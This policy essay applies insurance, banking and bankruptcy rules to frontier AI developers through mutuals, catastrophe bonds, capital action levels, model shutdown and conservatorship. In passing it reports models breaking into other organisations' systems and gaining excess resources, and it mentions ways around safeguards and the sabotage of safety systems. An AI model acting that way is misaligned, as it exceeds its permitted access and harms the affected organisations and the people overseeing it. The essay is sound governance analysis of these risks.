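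The usual model for pooled AI cover is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual of nuclear operators that Trout and colleagues consider critical to the industry's self-regulation. But it insures members against damage to their own plants and the cost of lost power. American Nuclear Insurers, which the operators don't own, covers their liability to the public. Members may be less willing to have their mutual pay third parties than to have it pay them. Shipowners' mutuals are a closer precedent because they cover third-party claims for over 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, though they have far more members than an AI mutual would.

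*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which has 37 authors, including employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes combining a mutual with private insurance, catastrophe bonds and a government layer. It expects private markets to cover catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty, and leaves most of the cost of larger ones to governments. CSIS describes the proposed layers as about $500 million of private cover below an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but the paper calls its proportions illustrative. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare the federal layer in stages, because nobody can set its size sensibly without data on losses.

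*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance. Its pool would absorb recurring, non-catastrophic losses, whereas Price-Anderson uses shared premiums only for rare, large losses. The Price-Anderson approach seems better for frontier developers, most of which can pay for small losses themselves.

### Making the other developers pay

Friedman's plan would have frontier developers cover one another without an insurer. If one caused a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, the others would have to pay the rest. The plan is modeled on state guaranty associations, which collect money from surviving insurers after one of them fails. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from figures such as computing power and revenue.

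Nobody would hold the money in advance. If a developer with $10 billion caused $50 billion of damage, the others would owe the remaining $40 billion, and a rival with a 30% share of that would owe $12 billion. If that rival had only $10 billion, it would fail too, and the other developers or the victims would bear the last $2 billion. Guaranty associations prevent such chains of failures by limiting what an insurer pays in a year, often to about 2% of its premiums. If developers' payments were limited to 2% of revenue, four rivals with $50 billion of revenue each would take ten years to pay $40 billion.

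Normally, a developer would have to use up its own money before its rivals paid, so it couldn't save itself by passing the bill to them. Friedman would consider exceptions, such as for a company close to a major safety breakthrough, and might treat the rivals' payments as loans. The breakthrough exception would be easy to abuse, because almost any frontier developer could claim to be close to one.

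### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds would raise the money before an accident and keep it out of reach of the developer's other creditors. Investors put cash into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a specified disaster happens, the entity pays out some or all of the cash, and the investors lose the amount paid out.

The bond proposal in AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to attract investors. A developer would pay 10% to 14% of the sum covered each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, together they could obtain $350 million to $500 million of cover, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion once the market had grown. But if each developer had its own bond, the victims of one accident could initially draw on only $70 million to $100 million.

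Developers could afford more cover. At these rates, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year, or 3% to 4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But investors might not supply that much, because an AI disaster would probably also lower the price of AI shares, and they could lose money on the bonds and their other investments at once.

The contract must also define what counts as a disaster. Paying only after a court award is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is faster, but the event may not correspond to real harm. AI Frontiers suggests that such an event could move the money into escrow until a court confirms liability. Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds can replace insurers' work, because someone still has to do a costly risk assessment. In the cyber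 market, bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover.

For a single $50 billion accident, the plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Who holds the money | Amount | Share of the damage | If it runs short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson (nuclear) | Site's insurers; operators pay the rest later | $15.5 billion | 31% | Congress decides |
| Government indemnity | Nobody in advance; taxpayers pay later | No stated limit | Up to 100% | Higher taxes or borrowing |
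| Compulsory $2 billion policy | Insurer or mutual | $2 billion | 4% | Developer's own assets |
| Shared residual liability | Nobody in advance; rivals pay later | Whatever the rivals can pay | Up to 100% | Victims bear the rest |
| Catastrophe bonds at first, if shared | Separate legal entity | $0.35–0.5 billion | About 1% | Developer's own assets |

### Capital rules for the insurer

If developers had to buy insurance, capital action levels could apply to the insurer instead of the developer. State law already applies these levels to insurers, and the model act does not exempt mutuals. A commissioner could enforce them without having to run an AI laboratory.

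The existing formula would capture little of the risk, though. Suppose a new mutual has $500 million of capital and five members, each paying $150 million a year for $2 billion of cover. If the formula treated the policies like the products liability policies described earlier, the charges for underpricing and fast growth would total about $243 million. The authorized control level would be $125 million, and the mutual's ratio would be 400%.

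Yet a single $2 billion claim would exceed the mutual's capital plus a year's premiums by $750 million. The formula leaves out this risk because its catastrophe charge covers only natural disasters. If regulators added the $2 billion claim to that charge, the ratio would fall to 48%, and the commissioner would have to take control of the mutual.

The mutual could raise capital or buy reinsurance, if any were available. It could also require retrospective premiums of $150 million from each of its five members to cover the missing $750 million. If the member that caused the accident had failed, the other four would owe $187.5 million each. A regulator could count these promises as capital only if the members were able to keep them, so it would still have to examine the developers' own finances.

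The risk-based capital formula mostly doesn't apply to captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. State captive laws usually set a fixed minimum for capital and let the regulator ask for more. Vermont's minimum starts at $250,000 for a pure captive, which insures only its parent company or group. This is 1/8,000 of the amount covered by a $2 billion policy. Risk retention groups report capital ratios, even though many are licensed as captives.

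Google, Meta and Microsoft already use captives for some risks, according to CSIS, and Trout and colleagues describe their proposed AI mutual as a group captive. Whether the action levels apply to the mutual could therefore depend on its licence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* would bar pure captives from satisfying the mandate, because a captive has little reason to challenge its owner, and would require a strong financial rating. A legislature could also apply the risk-based capital rules to every insurer that provides the compulsory cover.

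### Few members, shared losses and antitrust law

Price-Anderson spreads a loss over about 95 reactors, but an AI mutual might have only five members. A $10 billion loss would cost each of them $2 billion, compared with about $100 million per reactor. If losses are as heavy-tailed as some of the banks' operational losses, pooling might not reduce the capital that each member needs.

The pool's members could also run short of money at the same time. A way around one model's safeguards may work on others, so several developers could face claims at once. Even if only one developer caused harm, customers and investors might abandon the rest, which would then owe retrospective premiums just as their income fell. By contrast, most other reactors kept selling electricity after Three Mile Island, and regulated utilities could often pass costs on to customers.

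CSIS adds that reactors are in known places under one federal regulator, while a defect in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of companies. Frontier developers are easy to identify, so this is less of a problem for a mandate that applies only to them. But a policy would still have to specify when many small losses count as one catastrophe, and disputes over wording can last for years. The drugmaker Merck and its insurers argued until January 2024 over about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack, because the insurers said an exclusion for acts of war applied.

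Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors in a mutual would agree on safety standards and on the price of risk. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably be legal, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. Developers already cooperate more loosely. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported on joint work in September. In October, the White House and several companies announced a voluntary commitment, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a path toward self-regulation.

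Compulsory cover would make a mutual much more powerful than these arrangements. Federal law partly exempts state-regulated insurance from antitrust rules, but the exemption does not cover boycotts. If the five largest developers owned the only mutual and it refused to insure a start-up, the start-up could not legally train a frontier model. The law would have to require the mutual to insure any developer that met published standards.

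### Insurers' withdrawal from AI risks

Ordinary insurers are reducing their exposure to AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from business policies, and that state commissioners had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Standard wording for the exclusions became available in January. W.R. Berkley's version excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover over an accusation alone. Some insurers may never apply their exclusions, and AIG says it has no current plans to do so. Specialist insurers offer AI cover, but their limits are usually $25 million to $50 million.

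Most of these exclusions affect companies that use AI, not developers that might cause a catastrophe. But they make it less likely that insurers would sell a frontier developer $2 billion of cover, which fits Anthropic's warning to investors about the industry's capacity. A law requiring cover that nobody sold would unintentionally stop frontier development. The 2025 proposal therefore combines the mandate with a mutual or a compulsory pool.

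Insurers also withdrew from terrorism risks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Congress created a federal backstop the following year, which helped bring insurers back. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, whose view CSIS discusses, expect a private AI insurance market to develop like the one for cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to develop.

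Better loss estimates might shorten the wait for pooled cover. The federal government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Insurers could take part without selling any cover, and a regulator could compare their estimates before specifying the accident that a developer or mutual must be able to pay for.

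## What the cases share, and a set of action levels for an AI developer

The rules for insurers, banks, coal companies and nuclear operators differ most in who gets paid first and in how they have fallen short:

| | US insurers | EU insurers | US banks | Self-bonded US coal companies | US nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Capital against a formula for the insurer's risks | Capital against a one-in-200-year loss, and against a lower minimum | Capital against assets | Net worth, debts or credit rating | Insurance for the site, and ability to pay one instalment |
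| How often | Yearly | At least yearly, with immediate reports of a breach | Quarterly | Mostly from yearly accounts | Yearly |
| What each level compels | Plan; then examination and orders; then possible takeover; then compulsory takeover | Plan and new capital within 6 months; below the minimum, new capital within 3 months or loss of licence | Limits on dividends and growth; at the lowest level, closure within 90 days | New bond within 90 days, or an end to mining | No levels |
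| Discretion left | Wide at the top, very little at the bottom | Extensions of up to 7 years in a market crisis | Little | Little on paper, a lot in practice | Congress decides what to do above the cap |
| Who is paid first | Policyholders, ahead of general creditors | Policyholders, in most cases | Depositors, ahead of general creditors | Secured lenders, ahead of the state | Accident victims, from money meant for them |
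| Main failure | Insurers estimate their own claims, so the ratio missed many failures | An error in an insurer's own model can lower both requirements | Reported capital fell too late to prevent large losses | The rule demanded money when companies could least afford it | Cover ends at about $15.5 billion |

Bank regulators mostly acted on time once a bank reported low enough capital, but the reports came too late. Wyoming knew about Alpha's problems months before the bankruptcy but didn't enforce the rule, because an order to stop mining would have made the loss more likely. A scheme for AI developers could fail in either way.

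Insurance and banking law also rank the people they protect ahead of ordinary creditors, and let a public official run a failing company or transfer its business to a competitor. The coal rule does neither, nor does any US law on AI developers. A legislature that copied only the insurers' ratio and thresholds would therefore end up closer to the coal rule.

### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below is the author's own illustration and comes from no law or published proposal. It requires a developer to have enough money for a specified $20 billion accident, and treats that amount like the authorized control level in insurance. Capital means liquid assets minus payments due within a year, and the developer reports it every quarter. Suppose there is no accident, but the developer keeps losing money:

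| Capital ($ billions) | Ratio | Rule for an insurer | Nearest equivalent for the developer | What it would achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 225% | No action unless the insurer triggers a trend test | Forecast of capital for the next four quarters | Reveals a shortfall while investors are still willing to help |
| 35 | 175% | Recovery plan | Funding plan, and $10 billion moved into a trust for accident victims | Protects money while the developer can still spare it |
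| 25 | 125% | Examination, then orders | Outside examination of accounts, models and security, then orders | Finds errors in the ratio and dangers that the ratio omits |
| 18 | 90% | Regulator may take control | No large training runs or new releases without permission | Stops new risks and saves money |
| 12 | 60% | Regulator must take control | A conservator, an official appointed to run the company, takes over | Keeps the models secure and preserves the remaining money |

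The funding plan would state which computing contracts the developer can cancel and what it will do if investors refuse to help. With $35 billion in capital, the developer needs another $5 billion to get back to 200%. It could raise that amount from investors, or it could grow more slowly and cancel $5 billion of computing power due within the year, since the definition of capital subtracts those payments.

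The insurers' deadlines would be too long for an AI developer. A developer that loses $10 billion a quarter and has $35 billion on June 30 will have $25 billion on September 30. With 45 days to write a plan and 60 days for the regulator's answer, the answer could arrive as late as October 13, when the developer is already below the next level. Allowing 30 days for each step would bring the answer by August 29. The developer should move the $10 billion into the trust immediately, without waiting for approval of the plan.

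An examination could also change the ratio. If the developer has $25 billion of capital and examiners find that one of its models could cause a $30 billion accident, its ratio falls from 125% to 83% and the limits on training apply. An insurer can drop a level in the same way after an examiner finds missing reserves. The developer would pay for the outside experts, as insurers do.

The scheme differs most from insurance law at the 90% level, where an insurance commissioner may seize the company. An AI developer would first face limits on new training. Unlike an order to stop mining, these limits save money without cutting off income. The developer would still need to be free to fix security flaws and retrain a model to remove dangerous behaviour.

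At 60%, the takeover would be mandatory. A developer about to receive new investment could get the same 90-day grace period that insurers have under laws such as the New Hampshire Revised Statutes' *Mandatory Control Level Event*, as long as the limits on training stayed in force.

### Danger can rise while capital stays the same

The company in the table declines slowly, but the regulator would have less time after an accident. If the developer had $45 billion and paid $30 billion to victims, its ratio would fall from 225% to 75% at once, before the funding plan and the examination that should have come first. Silicon Valley Bank similarly failed two days after announcing a loss, too soon for the usual steps.

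The best reply is to update required capital whenever the developer's models become more dangerous. If a new model could cause a $60 billion accident, a developer with $45 billion in capital has a ratio of 75% before anyone is hurt. It would need permission to train or release the model, and the regulator could refuse until the developer raised more money or made the model safer.

It isn't obvious what counts as a new model, though. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that developers can build powerful systems by modifying existing models, combining them or connecting them to other software. They suggest that developers report at regular intervals and before any major decision likely to make their systems much more capable. Required capital could follow the same timetable, so that a developer couldn't avoid a recalculation by calling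 a new system an update.

Computing power would be a poor substitute for a case-by-case estimate. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but was almost certainly too small to be covered by S.B. 1047, a California bill with a threshold for training computation. The governor vetoed the bill later that month.

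Basing capital on danger could also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would increase the capital they need. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this problem about legal triggers in general. The incentive could be very strong. If a test raises the specified accident from $20 billion to $60 billion, the developer needs $80 billion more capital to stay above 200%. At 11% a year, the rate in the earlier OpenAI example, holding that capital would cost $8.8 billion a year.

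A legislature could reverse the incentive by assuming the worse accident until tests rule it out. Any developer planning a very large training run would start with a $60 billion requirement, and outside evaluators could reduce it to $20 billion. The developer would then want the tests done, but by lenient evaluators, so the regulator should choose the evaluators even if the developer pays them.

Triggers other than capital would avoid some of these estimates. For example, a rule could require the regulator to examine any developer that leaves a serious security flaw unfixed for 90 days, or whose model breaks into another organisation's systems, even if the developer's ratio is 225%. Nobody would need to estimate whether the flaw could cause $5 billion or $50 billion of damage. Triggers like these can also cover dangers that don't come from a model's abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the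 examples of a developer letting a foreign adversary steal an important algorithm, or failing to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

Bank regulators rarely used triggers that depended on their own judgment, so the triggers for AI should be as factual as possible. Whether a model entered somebody else's network is usually easier to establish than whether a company's safety culture is poor.

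### A rising share price loosens the limits

A high share price makes it easier for a developer to raise cash, even though the scheme doesn't count market value. Suppose the developer with $45 billion sells $35 billion of new shares. Its ratio rises from 225% to 400%, which frees it from every requirement in the table. It then uses the money to train a model that could cause a $60 billion accident. By the time it has spent the $35 billion and its ratio has fallen to 75%, the model already exists.

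Subtracting a year of payments only partly solves this. If the developer signs a computing contract that costs $7 billion a year for five years, its capital falls from $80 billion to $73 billion, and its ratio is still 365%. The calculation leaves out the other $28 billion it has promised to pay.

The regulator should therefore calculate the ratio before the developer commits itself, as Swiss insurers must before they pay a dividend. For this test, the calculation would subtract every payment the developer can't cancel and use the accident the planned model could cause. The result is 75%, so the developer would have to ask for permission.

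A law could also require developers to put part of the proceeds from every share sale into the trust. At a rate of 20%, the $35 billion sale would add $7 billion for accident victims. Developers would raise that money when investors were most eager to invest, whereas the coal companies had to find theirs when hardly anybody would lend to them. The trust wouldn't make the new model safer, so this requirement could only supplement the permission rule.

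### Released models remain in use

An insurer in trouble can stop selling policies. Its old policies then expire, and the claims shrink each year until the company has paid them all. An AI developer that stops training new models still has its existing ones, which can be just as dangerous next year.

A developer that runs its models on its own or rented computers can switch them off. The US government has already caused this once. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers worldwide, including Americans, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). The department later lifted the order.

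Withdrawing its models can ruin a developer's finances. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early study of how to withdraw dangerous models, warns that customers' applications may stop working and that customers may move to competitors. Suppose a developer has $18 billion, takes in $5 billion a quarter and spends $8 billion. Its money will last six quarters, but only just over two if it has to withdraw all its models and can't cut its costs. The study recommends replacing a withdrawn model with an earlier one, which would preserve some of the income. A regulator should usually try this before ordering a complete shutdown.

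Narrower measures may be enough in some cases. In October 2026, Anthropic told California's governor that it opposed requiring "kill switches" for whole models and preferred disabling a single AI agent or cutting off one customer (Rozen 2026, *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI*). In July, members of the US House had proposed letting officials order a full shutdown if a model puts human life or the economy at risk. A conservator would need both options, since cutting off one customer doesn't help if the fault is in the model itself.

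None of this works once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone with a copy can keep running it. As *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out, there is then "no company for a supervisor to sit inside". The regulator has to act before publication, because the scheme's limits at 90% would come too late for a model the developer published at 225%.

The trust can at least remain in place after a developer stops developing AI. The developer could have to keep money in it for the full five years of liability in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, much as an insurer holds reserves while it pays off its last claims. Unlike the insurer's risk, though, the developer's may not shrink over that time, and it may grow if people find new ways to misuse the AI model.

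### Who could run a seized developer?

A receiver for an insurer can hire people who have run other insurers, and can transfer the failed insurer's policies to a stronger company. Only a few companies know how to run a frontier AI developer, and all of them would be competitors of the one that failed. If a competitor took over, it would gain the failed company's models and secrets, and the industry would have one fewer independent developer. A competitor might also refuse to take over unless somebody else covered the victims' claims.

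The government could run the company itself. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into public institutions if they fail commercially. Institutions like the national laboratories would take over the research, and local or regional utilities would run the computing centres. Schneier and Sanders point out that the United States has long experience with national laboratories and supercomputing centres, and that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories.

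Their plan would set salaries at civil service levels, and employees who disliked this could leave. That may be acceptable in a gradual change of ownership, but it would be dangerous in the first weeks after a seizure. If the people who protect the weights and monitor the models resigned, the takeover could cause the accident it was supposed to prevent. A conservator should therefore keep paying market salaries. Retaining 500 essential employees at $2 million each would cost $1 billion a year, which a company with $12 billion can afford. This is another reason to take control well before the money runs out.

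Some critics oppose government control on principle. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for far-reaching political control. Temporary control could also become permanent. Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026) counts federal stakes in 40 companies and describes them as bids for control without an exit strategy. The government would also be a poor neutral caretaker, since it may want to use the models itself.

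A narrow mandate would answer part of this objection. The conservator could secure the models, keep safe services running and look for a buyer or new investors, but could not train more capable models. The law could end the conservatorship after a year, by a sale or an orderly closure, unless a court extended it. A published ratio also gives officials less room for favouritism than a case-by-case decision. The Trump administration's current approach offers less protection. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system whose rules the administration had not published by mid-October, so it was unclear which models they covered.

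### Receivership and bankruptcy

Even a capable conservator would need legal powers that don't exist yet. The U.S. Code's *Who may be a debtor* excludes domestic insurers and banks from liquidation under the bankruptcy laws, and generally from reorganisation too. The Senate's report on the law explains that other state and federal laws provide for their liquidation. An insurer therefore can't avoid its commissioner's control by filing for bankruptcy.

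The statute has no such exclusion for AI developers. A developer with a ratio of 65% could file for reorganisation, and its managers would normally stay in charge unless the court had reason to replace them. Most lawsuits against the company would stop. A regulator could generally still enforce safety rules, but couldn't collect the missing capital in the same way. A state couldn't solve this on its own, because Congress decides who may file for bankruptcy. If New York or California adopted action levels, the state's power to take over a developer might last only until the developer filed for bankruptcy.

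Bankruptcy also does little for accident victims. The U.S. Code lists ten kinds of unsecured claims that a bankrupt company or person must pay before the others. They include wages, taxes and some debts to grain farmers and fishermen. The only category specifically for death or personal injury covers victims of drunk drivers and drunk boat operators. Somebody injured by an AI system would normally rank as an ordinary unsecured creditor, alongside the company that rented chips to the developer.

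Suppose the developer has $12 billion left to distribute and no secured debts. Victims are owed $20 billion and suppliers $60 billion, so everybody gets 15 cents on the dollar and the victims collect $3 billion. If $10 billion of the money is in a trust for the victims, they collect that first and then share the other $2 billion with the suppliers, so the victims collect about $10.3 billion in total.

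The trust has to exist before the accident, because a bankruptcy court can undo many payments that an insolvent company makes to existing creditors in the 90 days before it files. If a developer set up a trust for its victims after the accident, its suppliers could ask for the money back. A trust funded at 175%, before anyone had a claim, would be much harder to challenge.

Congress could also change the ranking, as it has for railways. In a railway's reorganisation, claims for injury or death caused by its operations count as administrative expenses, according to the U.S. Code's *Priority claims* (2019). This puts them ahead of ordinary suppliers, even if the accident happened before the bankruptcy. Under the same rule for AI developers, victims with $20 billion of injury claims would collect the whole $12 billion. But the railway rule doesn't cover property damage, so it wouldn't help a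 hospital or bank whose computers an AI system had destroyed. A law for AI would need to cover at least some of those losses, because many AI accidents may cause no physical injury.

Another of the ten priorities could help with developers that belong to larger companies. It covers a company's promise to a federal bank regulator to maintain an insured bank's capital. If a technology company promised a regulator that it would support its AI subsidiary and then went bankrupt too, a similar priority would let the regulator be paid before the parent's ordinary creditors.

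Selling an AI developer's business would be harder than selling an insurer's policies. The law firm Baker Donelson warns that model weights, datasets and licences may be impossible to transfer without consent or regulatory clearance. Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm, explains that courts disagree about when a bankrupt company can keep certain contracts. Under the test used by a New York bankruptcy court, the existing managers can keep a contract that a court-appointed trustee would have to give up, so the company could lose a licence its models need if the managers were replaced. Courts in the circuits that include Delaware and California use a stricter test, under which even the existing managers may lose a licence that the law doesn't allow them to transfer.

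A special receivership law could settle these questions in advance. It would have to exclude frontier developers from ordinary bankruptcy, specify who appoints the conservator, rank victims ahead of suppliers and let essential contracts continue during a takeover. Without such a law, regulators would have little ability to carry out a takeover at the lowest action level.

### Examination powers and a crude ratio

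Given these problems, the scheme may be most useful at 125%, where the regulator has to examine the developer. An examination doesn't require a new kind of bankruptcy or someone to run an AI laboratory. It could reveal stolen weights, untested models or contracts missing from the accounts while the developer can still do something about them. It can also be worthwhile if the ratio is wrong, because a false alarm would use some money and staff time, whereas a mistaken takeover could destroy a sound company.

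The obvious objection is that a legislature could require examinations without any ratio, and it probably should, because dangerous developers may have plenty of money. Anthropic's ratio on the measure used here would be about 650%, so the scheme alone would never lead to an examination, even though several of its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Insurers don't have to be in trouble to be examined, either. Sutherland Asbill & Brennan note that insurers must submit to periodic examinations in every state where they sell their contracts.

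Regulators should therefore examine every frontier developer regularly, and the ratio should determine how they respond. They might examine a sound developer once a year and make recommendations. If the ratio fell below 150%, they would start a deeper examination immediately and could issue binding orders. The ratio would then add a deadline and a legal consequence to the examination. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank lacked both when they found serious problems but didn't force the bank to fix them in time.

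### Smaller developers and competition

Any requirement of this size favours rich companies. A developer needs $40 billion to stay above 200%, and holding that much would cost $4.4 billion a year at the 11% rate used above. That is about 6% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but more than four times the revenue of a start-up that earns $1 billion a year. In 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* put the French developer Mistral's valuation at about $6 billion. A company worth that much couldn't raise $40 billion even if it sold all its shares.

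A legislature could exempt small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an example, regulating only companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that this would spare start-ups and let a regulator with few experts concentrate on the most advanced companies. A developer might divide its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one. Such a split would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

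The exemption has a serious drawback, which Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for the biggest companies will not cover those models. A small developer can also publish the weights of a dangerous model, so the exemption would leave out the companies least able to pay for the damage.

Scaling the requirement to the worst accident a developer's models could cause seems better than a complete exemption. A start-up whose models could cause at most $2 billion of damage would need $4 billion to stay above 200%, and its cost would fall to $440 million a year. It could reduce that cost further by buying insurance. At the prices Trout gathered from insurers, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, compared with $220 million to hold the same amount in safe assets. The saving is modest, but a start-up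 can pay a premium much more easily than it can raise the capital.

Some start-ups would ask Google, Amazon or Microsoft for a guarantee instead. A guarantee would protect victims well, but those companies would probably want shares, exclusive contracts or influence over the start-ups' research in return. The capital rule could then reduce competition even if every start-up survived. A mutual that had to accept any developer meeting published standards would give start-ups an alternative.

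US developers also compete with companies that a US regulator can't supervise. Schneier and Sanders estimate that open-source and Chinese competitors, which give their models away, are only a few months behind the leading laboratories. If the regulator stopped a US developer from releasing a model at 90%, some customers would switch to a free one with no capital behind it. To limit this, a law could make US cloud companies hold capital for the free models they run for customers, but it couldn't cover copies that people run on their own computers.
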